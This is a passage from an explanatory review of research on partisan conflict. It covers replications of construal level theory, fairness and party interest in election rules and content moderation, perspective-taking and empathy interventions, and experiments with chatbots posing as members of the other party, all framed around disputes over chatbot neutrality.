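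This is the reverse of what construal level theory would suggest, since the two sides agreed more when the issue felt closer. But they agreed more because the liberals came to share the other side's disapproval, not because the liberals became more moderate. If people on both sides of the police-funding question imagined a biased answer misleading their own grandmother, they might agree that bias is a serious wrong and be angrier about it, while still disagreeing about which answers are biased.

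Researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect on moral judgment. The theory's proponents had reported that people judged good and bad deeds more extremely when the deeds were distant. Gong and Medin's *Construal levels and moral judgment* (2012) reports four experiments with the opposite result, in which people who thought concretely were more outraged by wrongdoing and more impressed by virtue. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes how psychologists in Belgrade later repeated experiments from both teams, with mixed results.

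The psychologist Sinan Alper argues in *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes* that the contradictory findings can be reconciled because the effect depends on people's core values, on whether they judge acts by rules or by consequences, and on how researchers induce abstract thought. The point about core values fits the model above. But a researcher with three explanations to choose from can account for almost any result after seeing it. The explanations would be more convincing if someone used them to predict which issues abstraction will polarize. A simpler possibility is that some of the conflicting findings are false positives.

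### What failed to replicate

Calderon and colleagues ran the largest test of the theory, published in final form in 2026. It had 11,775 participants, mostly young adults, at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Each person imagined everyday actions as either near or distant and chose a concrete or an abstract description for each. "Locking a door," for example, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house." Two of the four experiments closely followed well-known originals, and the other two adapted the same method. Positive values of *d* in the table mean that distance led to more abstract choices, as the theory predicts.

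| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original *d* | New *d* (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Living in a new home nearby or far away | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person like or unlike themselves | no single original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend with a 95 or 5 percent chance of moving | no single original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

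The original studies on time and space had only 32 and 68 participants, respectively. In the new experiment on time, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.1 among those who imagined tomorrow.

The result for social distance was significant, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. A flaw in the questionnaire explains it. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering than the concrete ones, as with "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock," and participants gave the more flattering descriptions to people like themselves. When the researchers adjusted for how positive each description sounded, the effect fell to almost zero (*d* = 0.006).

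*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) suggests that the problem extends beyond these four experiments. It repeated 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory with samples 2.5 times as large, for a total of 6,513 people. Only one of the 20 replicated, compared with roughly half of papers in broader replication efforts.

The theory's defenders have published a reply to the 27-country test, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing. They also consider the checks on those instructions poor. They cite other large, preregistered studies that support the theory, and present a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication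 that both show an effect of time.

The original data count against some of these objections. About 17 percent of participants failed a question about their instructions, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero. Calderon and colleagues also found no sign that effects varied by language or country, or that they were larger in laboratories where the near and distant versions felt further apart. Translation or attention could still have been a problem in some places. The two sides are closer on time than their exchange suggests, because when Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how positive the descriptions sounded, their estimate rose to 0.12 and was clearly above zero. That would still be a small effect, and it offers little support for effects of the other kinds of distance.

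### Tests of abstract thinking itself

The 27-country test examined whether distance makes people think abstractly. It did not measure political attitudes, and Calderon and colleagues explicitly excluded the effects of abstract thinking on judgment and behaviour. While preparing the test, they also told people directly to think about actions abstractly or concretely, which changed answers to the same questionnaire a great deal (*d* = 1.42). People can therefore think more abstractly when asked, and "why" questions may still affect their politics even if distance does not.

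The failure matters more for a plan that relies on distance. One such plan is to ask people to write rules for the chatbots of 2040, in the hope that the remote date will make them think about principles. This might still work as a partial veil of ignorance, since nobody knows which party will be in power then.

The record is also an indirect reason to doubt the mosque and tolerance results, which come from the same research tradition and had similarly small samples. An experiment with 64 people in two equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.7 or more. To show that the exercise affects conservatives and liberals differently, it would need an even larger effect or many more people. When journals publish only the striking results from small samples, the published effects tend to be too large.

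There seems to be no published direct replication of either the mosque or the tolerance experiments. The closest test concerns the values that abstract thinking is supposed to bring forward. PsyPost's *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* describes an earlier study in which both liberals and conservatives, after an abstract exercise, gave more weight to harm and fairness and less to a group of values that includes loyalty and authority. In *Does an Abstract Mind-Set Increase the Internal Consistency of Moral Attitudes*, Alper and Yilmaz (2020) looked for this shift toward harm and fairness in two preregistered studies with 694 people in the United States and Turkey, and did not find it. Alper's earlier work on political attitudes had also led them to expect that abstract thinking would make people's moral convictions more consistent, but it did not.

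This counts especially against the tolerance study, because its explanation depends on abstract thinking making fairness more important to conservatives. It has little bearing on the mosque result, because Alper and Yilmaz did not test whether liberals and conservatives moved closer on a disputed policy.

Attempts to replicate two related lines of research have also failed. *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?* tested whether abstract thinking determines if people who remember a good deed go on to do another or feel free to behave worse. FORRT, an organisation that keeps a public register of replications, lists a failed attempt to replicate it by Martuza and Kim in 2024. Other researchers tried to moderate people's political views with a more concrete exercise, asking them to explain complex policies. FORRT's list for the journal *Psychological Science* includes a 2021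 paper by Crawford and Ruscio that reports three preregistered failures to replicate the moderating effect.

No one appears to have tried "why" or "how" exercises on a dispute over chatbots. A useful experiment would include a group that did neither exercise, to distinguish a benefit of "why" questions from a harmful effect of "how" questions. It would also have to ask participants about both general rules and chatbots' actual answers, since people who agree on a principle can still disagree about a concrete case.

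## Do people keep to a fair principle when their party stands to lose?

Political scientists have known for decades that people can share a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested the common claim in political theory that a democracy needs almost everyone to agree on its basic rules. They interviewed a random 1 percent of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with general statements, for example that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that the minority should be free to criticise the majority.

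The voters also judged ten statements that applied these principles. One was that the city should let an admitted Communist give a speech favouring Communism. None of the ten got the same answer from 90 percent of the voters. Most people in both towns wanted only taxpayers to vote in local referendums on tax-funded projects, which contradicts the principle of an equal chance. College-educated people usually gave the most consistent answers, but even in the better-educated group, 75.8 percent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee wanted this restriction.

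Party made almost no difference to the answers, while education made the most. The interviews therefore show how much people can disagree about applying a general principle they share, but not what partisanship adds to that disagreement. The answers are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a Black candidate had campaigned a few months earlier and white residents had not tried to stop it.

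*Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (Femia, 1979) disputes the study on theoretical and empirical grounds. The study's two university towns also don't represent the country, and its exact percentages are dated. Smith (2011) reports that Americans have become more willing to let people with unpopular ideas speak. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, the share who would let a Communist speak rose from 53 percent in 1972 to 64 percent in 2010.

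Today people often split by party over how to apply a principle. In recent surveys compiled in a campus free-speech toolkit from WashU, a university in St. Louis, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans toward protests about racial injustice (85 to 56 percent) and less favourable toward protests against certifying the 2020 election (39 to 73 percent). The two protests differed in more than the side they helped, so favouritism may not fully explain these gaps. To isolate the effect of party interest, researchers have to keep the rule the same and change only who gains from it.

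### Election rules

Of the rules researchers have used to study this question, election rules are the closest parallel to a neutrality rule for AI. People expect election rules to treat the parties alike, but changing them often helps one party more than the other.

Two political scientists asked Americans whether ten changes would make elections more or less fair. A week later, they asked the same people whether they supported four changes that members of their own party had rated among the most unfair. These included a civics test for voters and the removal of inactive voters from the rolls. The researchers randomly varied whether the question called the people affected only "voters" or "citizens", or also said that they tended to support the Republican or the Democratic Party. Participants had already rated the changes for fairness, so they could not adjust those ratings to suit their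 party.

The researchers ran the study in 2017 and again in 2018, with about 1,300 partisans completing both surveys each time. On a four-point scale, Democrats' support for a change was typically about 0.2 points higher when it would keep Republicans from voting than when it would keep Democrats from voting. For Republicans, the difference was mostly between a quarter and half a point. In the first study, this difference moved the average Republican from slightly opposing removing inactive voters to slightly supporting it.

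People who had personally rated a change as unfair also became less opposed when it helped their side. Among these Democrats, opposition fell by 0.12 to 0.14 points on three of the four changes in the first study, and the drop was statistically significant on only one change in the second. Republicans' opposition fell more consistently. But the average person who had called a change unfair did not come to support it in either party, and Democrats' opposition to a poll tax, which nearly all of them thought unfair, did not change.

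People supported a change less when they thought it unfair, but party advantage moved their support by almost the same amount however unfair they thought it was. The two influences roughly added together. Fairness therefore didn't work as a veto, which would have stopped party advantage from mattering to people who thought a change unfair. This makes the third step that a framing must achieve, keeping its influence once people learn who gains, a matter of degree. A principle can keep most of its influence and still lose some of it to party interest.

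### A fair map or a favourable one

McCarthy (2019), in *The Limits of Partisanship in Citizen Preferences on Redistricting*, gives a more hopeful account. Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral district boundaries, and a gerrymander is a map drawn to favour one party. In May 2018, McCarthy ran an online experiment with 1,420 Americans. Democrats saw maps of Maryland and Republicans saw maps of North Carolina. In each state, the existing map was a gerrymander that favoured the participants' own party.

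Each participant chose one of four maps: the existing one, one that a nonpartisan commission might draw, one that favoured their own party even more, and one that favoured the other party. A comparison group made the same choice for an invented state with invented parties. The nonpartisan map was the most popular in every group. About 65 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats chose it, while about 20 percent in each party chose the map that favoured their own side even more. Real party names made people somewhat less likely to choose a fair map, especially those who saw their party as an important part of their identity.

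A surprising number of Democrats picked the map that favoured Republicans. That map would have split Maryland's eight seats four to four, and McCarthy suspects that some people thought an even split was fair, even though more of the state's voters were Democrats. The word "fair" is just as ambiguous when applied to chatbots, since people who want fair answers may or may not mean equal space for each side.

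In August 2018, McCarthy gave 2,184 people a simpler choice between letting their own party's legislators draw a map that won the party every seat in a state and handing the job to a nonpartisan commission. The commission would give Democrats five of eight seats in Maryland and Republicans six of nine in Indiana. Seventy-four percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans supported the commission. When McCarthy told Democrats that Republicans elsewhere would gerrymander without restraint, their support fell by 6 percentage points. The equivalent message had no such effect on Republicans, and an offer of cooperation from the other party did not raise support in either group.

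McLaughlin (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Party Over Principles*. In October 2023, about 1,500 Americans read about a new map for their own state's legislature. They read that it came from a strictly nonpartisan, nonprofit organisation and reflected the state's voters more accurately than the existing map. Some also learned that their party would probably lose seats, that their own district would be less likely to have a representative from their party, or both. A second experiment, with about 1,000 people, repeated the test of losing seats and added a group who read about an unfair map that would help their party.

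| Experiment | What the fair choice meant | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, second | Own party gives up the chance of three extra seats but keeps its majority | 74% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| McLaughlin, first | New map, no mention of who gains | 51% |
| | New map, own party loses seats | 22% |
| | New map, own party less likely to hold the local seat | 21% |
| McLaughlin, second | New map, no mention of who gains | 51% |
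| | New map, own party loses seats | 39% |
| | Keeping the existing map and refusing an unfair gain | 66% |

The last row explains much of the contrast. About two-thirds of McLaughlin's participants turned down a map that would unfairly help their party, close to the three-quarters who chose the commission in McCarthy's second experiment. In both cases, the selfish option was an obvious power grab. Participants in McLaughlin's other groups could protect their party by keeping the existing map, and nobody had told them it was a gerrymander. People may feel less unfair keeping an advantage than taking a new one.

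Other differences favoured the commission. The participant's party lost three seats under it but kept its majority in the state's delegation. McCarthy's participants judged a named state that most of them presumably did not live in, while McLaughlin's judged their own.

The results fit McLaughlin's prediction that people would fight harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people distrust change. Only about half chose the fair map even when they had no reason to think it would hurt their party. In McCarthy's first experiment, however, only about 10 percent of participants chose the current map when they could see its contorted districts next to a neat nonpartisan alternative, which suggests that distrust of change has limits. The size of the loss effect is also uncertain. The same wording lowered support by 29 points in one of McLaughlin's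 experiments and by 12 in the other, perhaps because the second did less to screen out inattentive participants.

Referendums on redistricting have gone both ways. McCarthy notes that Californians and Utahns approved independent redistricting even though it reduced the power of the party that most voters in their state preferred. Ohio's voters kept a partisan process in 2024, according to McLaughlin. The California and Utah votes show that people sometimes give up a real advantage outside a survey, but statewide totals don't show how many members of the party that stood to lose voted for the change.

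### When people see a principle on their own side

Partisans may be able to side with their party and still think they are being fair if someone gives them a fair-sounding reason. *Do Democratic Principles Constrain the Effectiveness of Elite Cues on Election Rules?* (2020) raises the possibility that leaders can change what the public counts as fair, which would make fairness a weaker limit on them. In related experiments that McLaughlin summarises, people tended to reject open attempts by their party's leaders to manipulate elections. But leaders could win supporters over by defending a self-serving rule in the name of democratic principles.

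This is a particular problem for impartiality framings because anyone can use the language of impartiality. A party that wanted chatbots to favour its positions would call the current answers biased and its own preferred answers balanced. But McLaughlin also cites a study in which reminding people about fairness reduced the influence of party interest on their views of election reforms. An appeal to fairness could therefore restrain partisans if they use it to examine their own side's proposal, or help them hide their partisanship if they use it to defend that proposal.

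Values can guide people's choice of rules even when their own interests are clear. In *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023) had 252 people in Britain and France vote in laboratory elections under both plurality, where each person voted for one candidate, and approval voting, where they could vote for as many as they liked. The computer assigned each voter a position from 0 to 20, and voters could earn more money the closer the winning candidate was to their position.

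Participants then chose a voting system for two more elections, once after learning their position and once before. In some sessions, approval voting had spread the money more evenly in the trial elections. In those sessions, people with egalitarian views outside the laboratory tended to choose approval voting, and people with less egalitarian views tended to choose plurality. This pattern held even when they knew their position and therefore which system would pay them most, and they still disagreed when they did not know. But the positions were temporary and had no party names attached, so participants had no rival to keep out of power.

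### Removing false headlines

The dispute over what social media companies should remove is closer in subject to the one over AI. In both, private companies decide how to handle political claims, and each party suspects them of favouring the other. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, consider three explanations for why Democrats and Republicans disagree:

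- **Fact gap:** they disagree about which posts are false.
- **Party promotion:** they want to keep falsehoods that help their own party and remove those that hurt it, whatever they believe about accuracy.
- **Preference gap:** they disagree about whether companies should remove false posts at all, whichever party benefits.

In the summer of 2021, the researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. One of the headlines used claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. To reduce the fact gap, the researchers told participants that independent fact-checkers had found the headlines false. They measured party promotion by checking whether members of a party treated the two headlines differently, which would mean they were favouring a side. Any remaining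 difference between the parties would point to a preference gap.

Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69 percent of the time and Republicans 34 percent. Republicans were equally reluctant whichever party the headline favored. Democrats wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that favored Republicans and 64 percent of those that favored their own party, so they showed some party promotion. But they were still 30 points more willing than Republicans to remove headlines that favored Democrats. If each side had simply been protecting itself, Republicans would have been more willing to remove those headlines. Republicans also called removal censorship in 65 percent of their answers, compared with 29 percent for Democrats.

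Although participants were warned that the headlines were false, they still rated about a fifth of them as accurate, and members of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited their side. Appel and colleagues therefore checked the results in several ways. Among people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The same was true for eight headlines that both parties rated about equally inaccurate.

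In a further analysis, Democrats were 10.3 points less willing to remove a headline that suited their party. An estimated 6.5 of those points, or 62 percent, came from believing their own side's headlines more. The other 4 points or so look like deliberate favouritism, assuming that no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed. Even so, 4 points is small compared with a preference gap of 30 to 41 points, which differences in belief barely explained.

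These figures are not shares of the total disagreement, because party promotion widened the gap on one kind of headline relative to the other. They do show how perfect impartiality could change the gap between the parties. If Democrats became as strict with their own side's falsehoods as with the other side's, the gap would be about 41 points on both kinds of headline. If they became as lenient with the other side's as with their own, it would be about 30. In this experiment, then, making everyone consistent could have increased overall disagreement as easily as reduced it.

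A separate experiment supports the finding that preferences matter more than favouritism. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 2,564 people considered posts that denied election results, the Holocaust, climate change or the value of vaccines. The poster's party made little or no difference to their decisions, but on all four subjects Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove the posts.

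Both experiments asked about hypothetical decisions, so favouring one's party brought no real reward. It is also unclear how deeply rooted the preference gap is. Appel and colleagues note that Republican leaders had spent years describing the removal of online content as censorship, and that a study from about fifteen years earlier had found Democrats more protective of free speech. Some people may have learned their principle from their party and come to hold it sincerely. That would make the earlier distinction between conflicts of interest and conflicts of values hard to apply, because a value that people now apply evenly may have started as a party position.

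### Weakening the pull of party labels

Party cues can change people's view of a proposal even when the cues contain no information about its content, so warning people about this influence might help. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, tested such a warning in an online experiment with 798 US adults.

All participants were asked to think carefully before giving their views on eight policies. Some policies were familiar, such as a higher minimum wage, and others were obscure, such as electronic filing systems for government agencies. For each policy, participants were randomly assigned to see either no cue or a cue that one party in Congress supported it and the other opposed it. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group also read a warning that politicians in both parties sometimes support policies that many of their own voters would reject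 after careful thought.

The cues changed support considerably, as the table shows in percentage points. If the warning worked, the numbers in the second column should have the opposite sign to those in the first.

| Who saw which cue | Effect of the cue | Change when people had read the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, told that Republicans support the policy | +30.4 | −13.8 (*P* = .016) |
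| Republicans, told that Democrats support it | −26.0 | −4.0 (not significant) |
| Democrats, told that Democrats support it | +5.2 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Democrats, told that Republicans support it | −20.2 | +6.0 (*P* = .085) |

The warning clearly weakened one of the four effects. Republicans became less inclined to follow their own party, but they were just as inclined to reject what Democrats supported. The 13.8-point change among Republicans concerns following their own party, so it is not equivalent to the 6-point change among Democrats, which concerns reacting against the other party. Ferrari's summary for general readers, *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, calls the two equivalent. Democrats had little room to follow their party further, since about 85 percent already supported the policies without a cue.

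Even the clearest result needs some caution. With four tests, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a *P* value below .0125, and this result's was .016. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. Republicans' support without a cue was about 61 percent, so a 30-point rise would bring it to nearly 92 percent, higher than support among Democrats whose own party backed the policies. The direction of the effect is more believable, because people who read the warning also became less confident that they could tell what a policy contained from the party behind it.

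A different remedy is to tell people more about the policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues decide their opinion. Encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. This suggests that giving people something specific to judge works better than general appeals to be thoughtful or impartial. For chatbots, that would mean showing people the proposed rule and some answers written under it before they hear which politicians support or oppose it.

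### When fairness restrains partisanship

Partisans seem most likely to keep to a fair rule when breaking it would be an obvious grab for power and keeping it would do their party little harm. They are less likely to when they can protect an existing advantage by doing nothing, when party is central to their identity, or when a leader offers a principled excuse. In the headline experiments, however, Republicans showed no favouritism at all, and most of the disagreement remained.

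For AI, much may depend on how fair people think chatbots already are. If Democrats think today's chatbots are roughly fair and Republicans think they lean left, Democrats will see a rule that moves answers to the right as a loss, while Republicans will see it as correcting an unfair advantage. Each side could then defend its position as the fair one. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking people to endorse a neutrality rule for chatbots and then telling them which party's preferred answers would have to change, with the party chosen at random. Such a test could use the design of the two-wave election study, whose results suggest that support would fall among people whose party loses but would not disappear.

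## Does taking the other side's perspective reduce conflict?

Partisans find it hard to set aside their own side's interests once they know who gains, but they can take the other side's perspective without doing so. For example, the Democrat who called the police-funding answer biased can keep that opinion while working out why the Republican called it biased too.

### Imagining, hearing and caring

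People use the word "empathy" for several things. The Democrat could imagine how the answer looks to the Republican, which is perspective-taking in the strict sense. The Democrat could instead ask the Republican and listen to the reply, which the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman call perspective-getting. Psychologists also study empathic concern, which means sympathy for someone in distress. The Democrat could feel sorry for an upset Republican without understanding the complaint.

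People who only imagine an opponent's view rely on what they already believe about opponents, which is often wrong. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 248 Democrats to predict how a typical Republican would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. The Democrats' guesses were far off (*d* = 1.49). They thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much closer (*d* = 0.24). Hearing from a real opponent can correct such mistakes, although one opponent may not be typical.

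Perspective-taking differs from impartiality because it adds another partial viewpoint, whereas a veil of ignorance takes viewpoints away. After taking the Republican's perspective, the Democrat has two views of the police-funding answer to weigh, but no guidance on how to weigh them and no idea what a third user would want. The difference between the two methods can affect people's judgments, as it did in Huang and colleagues' car dilemma.

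### Caring people can be more partisan

In 2016, American political scientists measured empathic concern in a national survey of 1,000 people, using statements such as one about feeling protective toward someone being taken advantage of. People with the highest possible score were about 27 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to give the other party the worst rating on a seven-point scale. But they were also about 32 points more likely to say they would not mind at all if a relative married a supporter of that party or a neighbour put up its campaign sign.

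The same researchers had 1,232 students in Houston read about a campus protest against a speaker known for insulting one of the parties. The protest forced the university to cancel the speech, and a protester's sign hit a bystander who wanted to hear it. The researchers randomly varied which party the speaker had insulted. Among students with fairly high empathic concern, the wish to stop the speech averaged 3.77 on a seven-point scale when the speaker had insulted their own party and 3.22 when the speaker had insulted the other one. Of these students, 68 percent found the bystander's injury at least slightly funny when the bystander had come to hear a speaker from the other side, compared with 54 percent when the speaker was from their own side.

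The researchers' explanation is that people feel concern mainly for their own group, and that this concern turns into anger at anyone who seems to threaten it. However, they measured people's existing empathy and did not try to increase it. Empathic people may differ from others in ways the survey missed, so the results do not show that asking partisans to care about their opponents would backfire.

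Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024), in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, repeated both studies in the Netherlands. Among 1,258 Dutch voters, empathic concern was again associated with more polarized feelings about parties. But people who habitually took others' perspectives had less polarized feelings, whereas the American researchers had found no clear link. Gillissen and colleagues argue that the American result was fragile, because a standard regression on the same data finds a statistically significant link. Their own result is also a little fragile, since it was clear on only some measures of party feeling and absent on others.

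They also ran the protest experiment with 438 Dutch students, about half as many as they had planned. The more a student tended to take other people's perspectives, the less it mattered which side the speaker was on, and the students with the highest scores showed no bias. Unlike in Houston, empathic concern did not significantly increase the bias.

Empathic ability, or skill at reading other people's feelings, can also have opposite effects in the two parties. In *Screw Those Guys*, Allamong and Peterson (2020) told Americans about a partisan who might lose health insurance if the Affordable Care Act were repealed. Democrats with greater empathic ability felt more warmly toward people in this position and were more supportive on policy, while Republicans with greater empathic ability felt less warmly toward them. The difference was larger when the person at risk belonged to the other party.

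### Imagining an opponent's reasons

Few researchers have tried perspective-taking where partisans usually encounter each other's opinions. In 2017, Saveski, Gillani and colleagues, in *Perspective-Taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media*, offered Twitter users a browser extension that replaced their feed with that of a left-leaning or right-leaning stranger. Before the first swap, a random half of users read a short prompt suggesting that, if they saw views they disagreed with, they think of a time they had disagreed with a friend. Of the 1,611 participants, 91 percent leaned left.

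In a study by Saveski and colleagues, users who saw an opposing feed agreed less that they could understand why someone might hold its views than users who saw a like-minded feed, by 11.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those who saw an opposing feed, the prompt raised understanding by 7.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 15.3. This benefit is uncertain because the prompt's overall effect was not significant and the researchers chose this comparison after looking at the results. Although the paper's title mentions affective polarization, the study did not measure how users felt about the other party. Participants had also chosen to install a tool for seeing other people's feeds, which most partisans would probably not do.

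People tend to become more open to an opposing view when they come up with arguments against their own position, a technique called self-persuasion. In an account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Tormala gives the example of asking someone who opposes stricter gun laws to think of reasons why such laws might be reasonable. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) report three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people in which the technique worked less well when participants argued from the perspective of someone who held the opposing view.

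The researchers attribute this drawback to people choosing arguments that appeal to the opponent's values rather than their own. For example, a Republican might dislike the idea of a chatbot that says which side has the better evidence on police funding. If asked for arguments in its favour, they might think of a politician who lies about crime figures and gets away with it. If asked to argue as a Democrat would, they might write that the chatbot would stop right-wing misinformation, which gives a Republican no reason to want it. Consistent with this explanation, the drawback was smaller when participants imagined an opponent who shared most of their values.

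This is weaker evidence against perspective-taking than it may sound. Catapano and colleagues compared it with arguing from one's own standpoint, which is itself an effective technique. Participants who took the opponent's perspective gained less, but that doesn't mean they became more hostile than if they had done nothing. The study also measured openness to a policy position, not dislike of the people who hold it.

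### Believing that empathy is useful

Another approach is to persuade partisans that empathy is worth the effort. Santos, Voelkel and colleagues (2022), in *Belief in the Utility of Cross-Partisan Empathy Reduces Partisan Animosity*, report four studies with 4,748 participants. In the first two, people who thought it useful to understand their opponents had more politically diverse friends and were less hostile to the other party. Those two studies cannot establish what causes what, since having friends in the other party could make empathy seem useful.

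The other two were experiments. In one, researchers encouraged some people to see empathy as a political resource and others to see it as a weakness, and the first group became less polarized in their feelings. In the other, participants wrote messages to members of the opposing party. According to Stanford News (2022), readers were 98 percent more likely to see a message as empathic, and 64 percent more likely to see it as persuasive, if its writer had learned that empathy is useful. The messages also reduced the readers' animosity and moderated their attitudes. The readers benefited without doing the exercise themselves, which is a rare result in the literature.

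The percentages are relative, so they are a poor guide to how many readers found the messages persuasive. A 64 percent increase would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 16 percent, but a rate of 40 percent to about 66 percent. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the exercise. If telling people that empathy is a weakness made them more hostile, part of the difference comes from harm to one group, not benefit to the other. The "how" questions in the mosque study raised the same problem.

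Santos told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knew how long the effects last after an interaction (*Empathizing With the Opposition May Make You More Politically Persuasive*). *Positive beliefs about cross-partisan empathy can strengthen Americans' support for democracy* (Santos, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024), a later study with 4,350 participants, extended the idea from feelings about the other party to support for democratic practices.

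### Hearing real people's stories

The longest-lasting effects come from conversations on doorsteps and by phone, though mostly on a different outcome. *Durably reducing transphobia*, by Broockman and Kalla, describes a campaign in South Florida in which canvassers went door to door and encouraged voters to take the perspective of others. One conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice toward transgender people for at least three months.

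In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three more field experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about undocumented immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them. The effect on attitudes toward immigrants lasted at least four months, but it was small (*d* = 0.08). With an effect of that size, about 53 percent of the treated group would score above the comparison group's average.

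These conversations combined several techniques. To find out which ones mattered, Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, ran three field experiments in which canvassers left some of them out. One omitted technique was a prompt to recall a similar experience from the voter's own life, much like the Twitter users' disagreement with a friend. Conversations without the prompts worked as well as those with them, and hearing about the experiences of someone in the group was enough to durably reduce prejudice. Imagining therefore had no detectable effect beyond that of the story. The experiments did not test whether imagining would work without a story.

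It is less clear why stories work. Kalla and Broockman found that stories changed several things that might reduce prejudice. But *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), which uses their study as an example, warns that tests of this kind rely on unstated assumptions.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to conflict between political parties. The canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice toward groups with little political power, but a Republican who hears a Democrat's story about a chatbot is listening to someone whose party may win the next election and rewrite the rules for AI.

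The best field evidence on partisan animosity is about canvassers rather than the voters they spoke to. *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* (Kalla and Broockman, 2022) surveyed 150 mostly liberal activists before and after they worked on three campaigns, two about immigration and one for Joe Biden in 2020. The activists asked voters for their opinions and reasons, told a personal story and invited one in return. Voters shared a story in 74 percent of the conversations.

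On the feeling thermometer, the activists' average rating of Trump voters rose by 4.5 points from a very cold 17.9, and that of Republican voters rose by 3.8 points from 30.6. Their feelings about Republican politicians did not noticeably change. The typical activist answered the second survey 7 days after their last conversation in one immigration campaign and 23 days after in the other, so the change lasted longer than a passing mood. Asked what had surprised them, 26 percent of Biden's canvassers described an emotional connection that made opponents seem more human, while about 7 percent described bad experiences.

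There was no comparison group, so something else could have made the activists' feelings warmer. Kalla and Broockman think this unlikely, because the same change appeared in three different periods and elections usually make partisans more hostile. The activists were also unusual because they had agreed to spend their working hours listening to people they disagreed with, and they did so to win votes. Nobody measured whether the voters felt warmer toward Democrats.

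### Chatbots that speak for the other party

Most people avoid conversations with political opponents, and several research teams have tried replacing the opponent with a chatbot. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 608 partisans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and spending a period of time thinking about their own death. People found the conversation with a human about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. When a chatbot played a typical member of the other party, the equivalent was 5.1 minutes.

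In the main test of warmth, Democrats who spent ten minutes learning from a "Republican" chatbot how Republicans think about environmental policy then rated Republicans at 29.2 on the feeling thermometer. Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders gave ratings of about 17. A separate experiment asked members of both parties to choose between a real conversation with someone from the other party and reflecting on death. The conversation was chosen by 67 percent of those who had talked with an out-party chatbot, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. Participants had to do what they chose, which gave them a reason not to pick the conversation just to be polite.

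The warmth faded within a week. In a further experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised ratings of Republicans by 9.8 points immediately but by only 1.0 point a week later, which was no longer statistically significant. An exploratory analysis that pooled two follow-ups found a small remaining effect (*d* = 0.12), mostly among the more extreme half of partisans. Some of the immediate rise may also reflect participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted, since the purpose of a question about Republicans is easier to guess after a chat about Republicans than after a chat about pets.

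Both of the team's simulated partisans took more extreme positions than the real partisans they represented. The "Republican" chatbot was still much closer to real Republicans than Democrats' own guesses had been, and Democrats' beliefs became considerably more accurate. The "Democrat" chatbot was further from real Democrats (*d* = 0.56) than Republicans' guesses had been, though Republicans' accuracy also improved a little.

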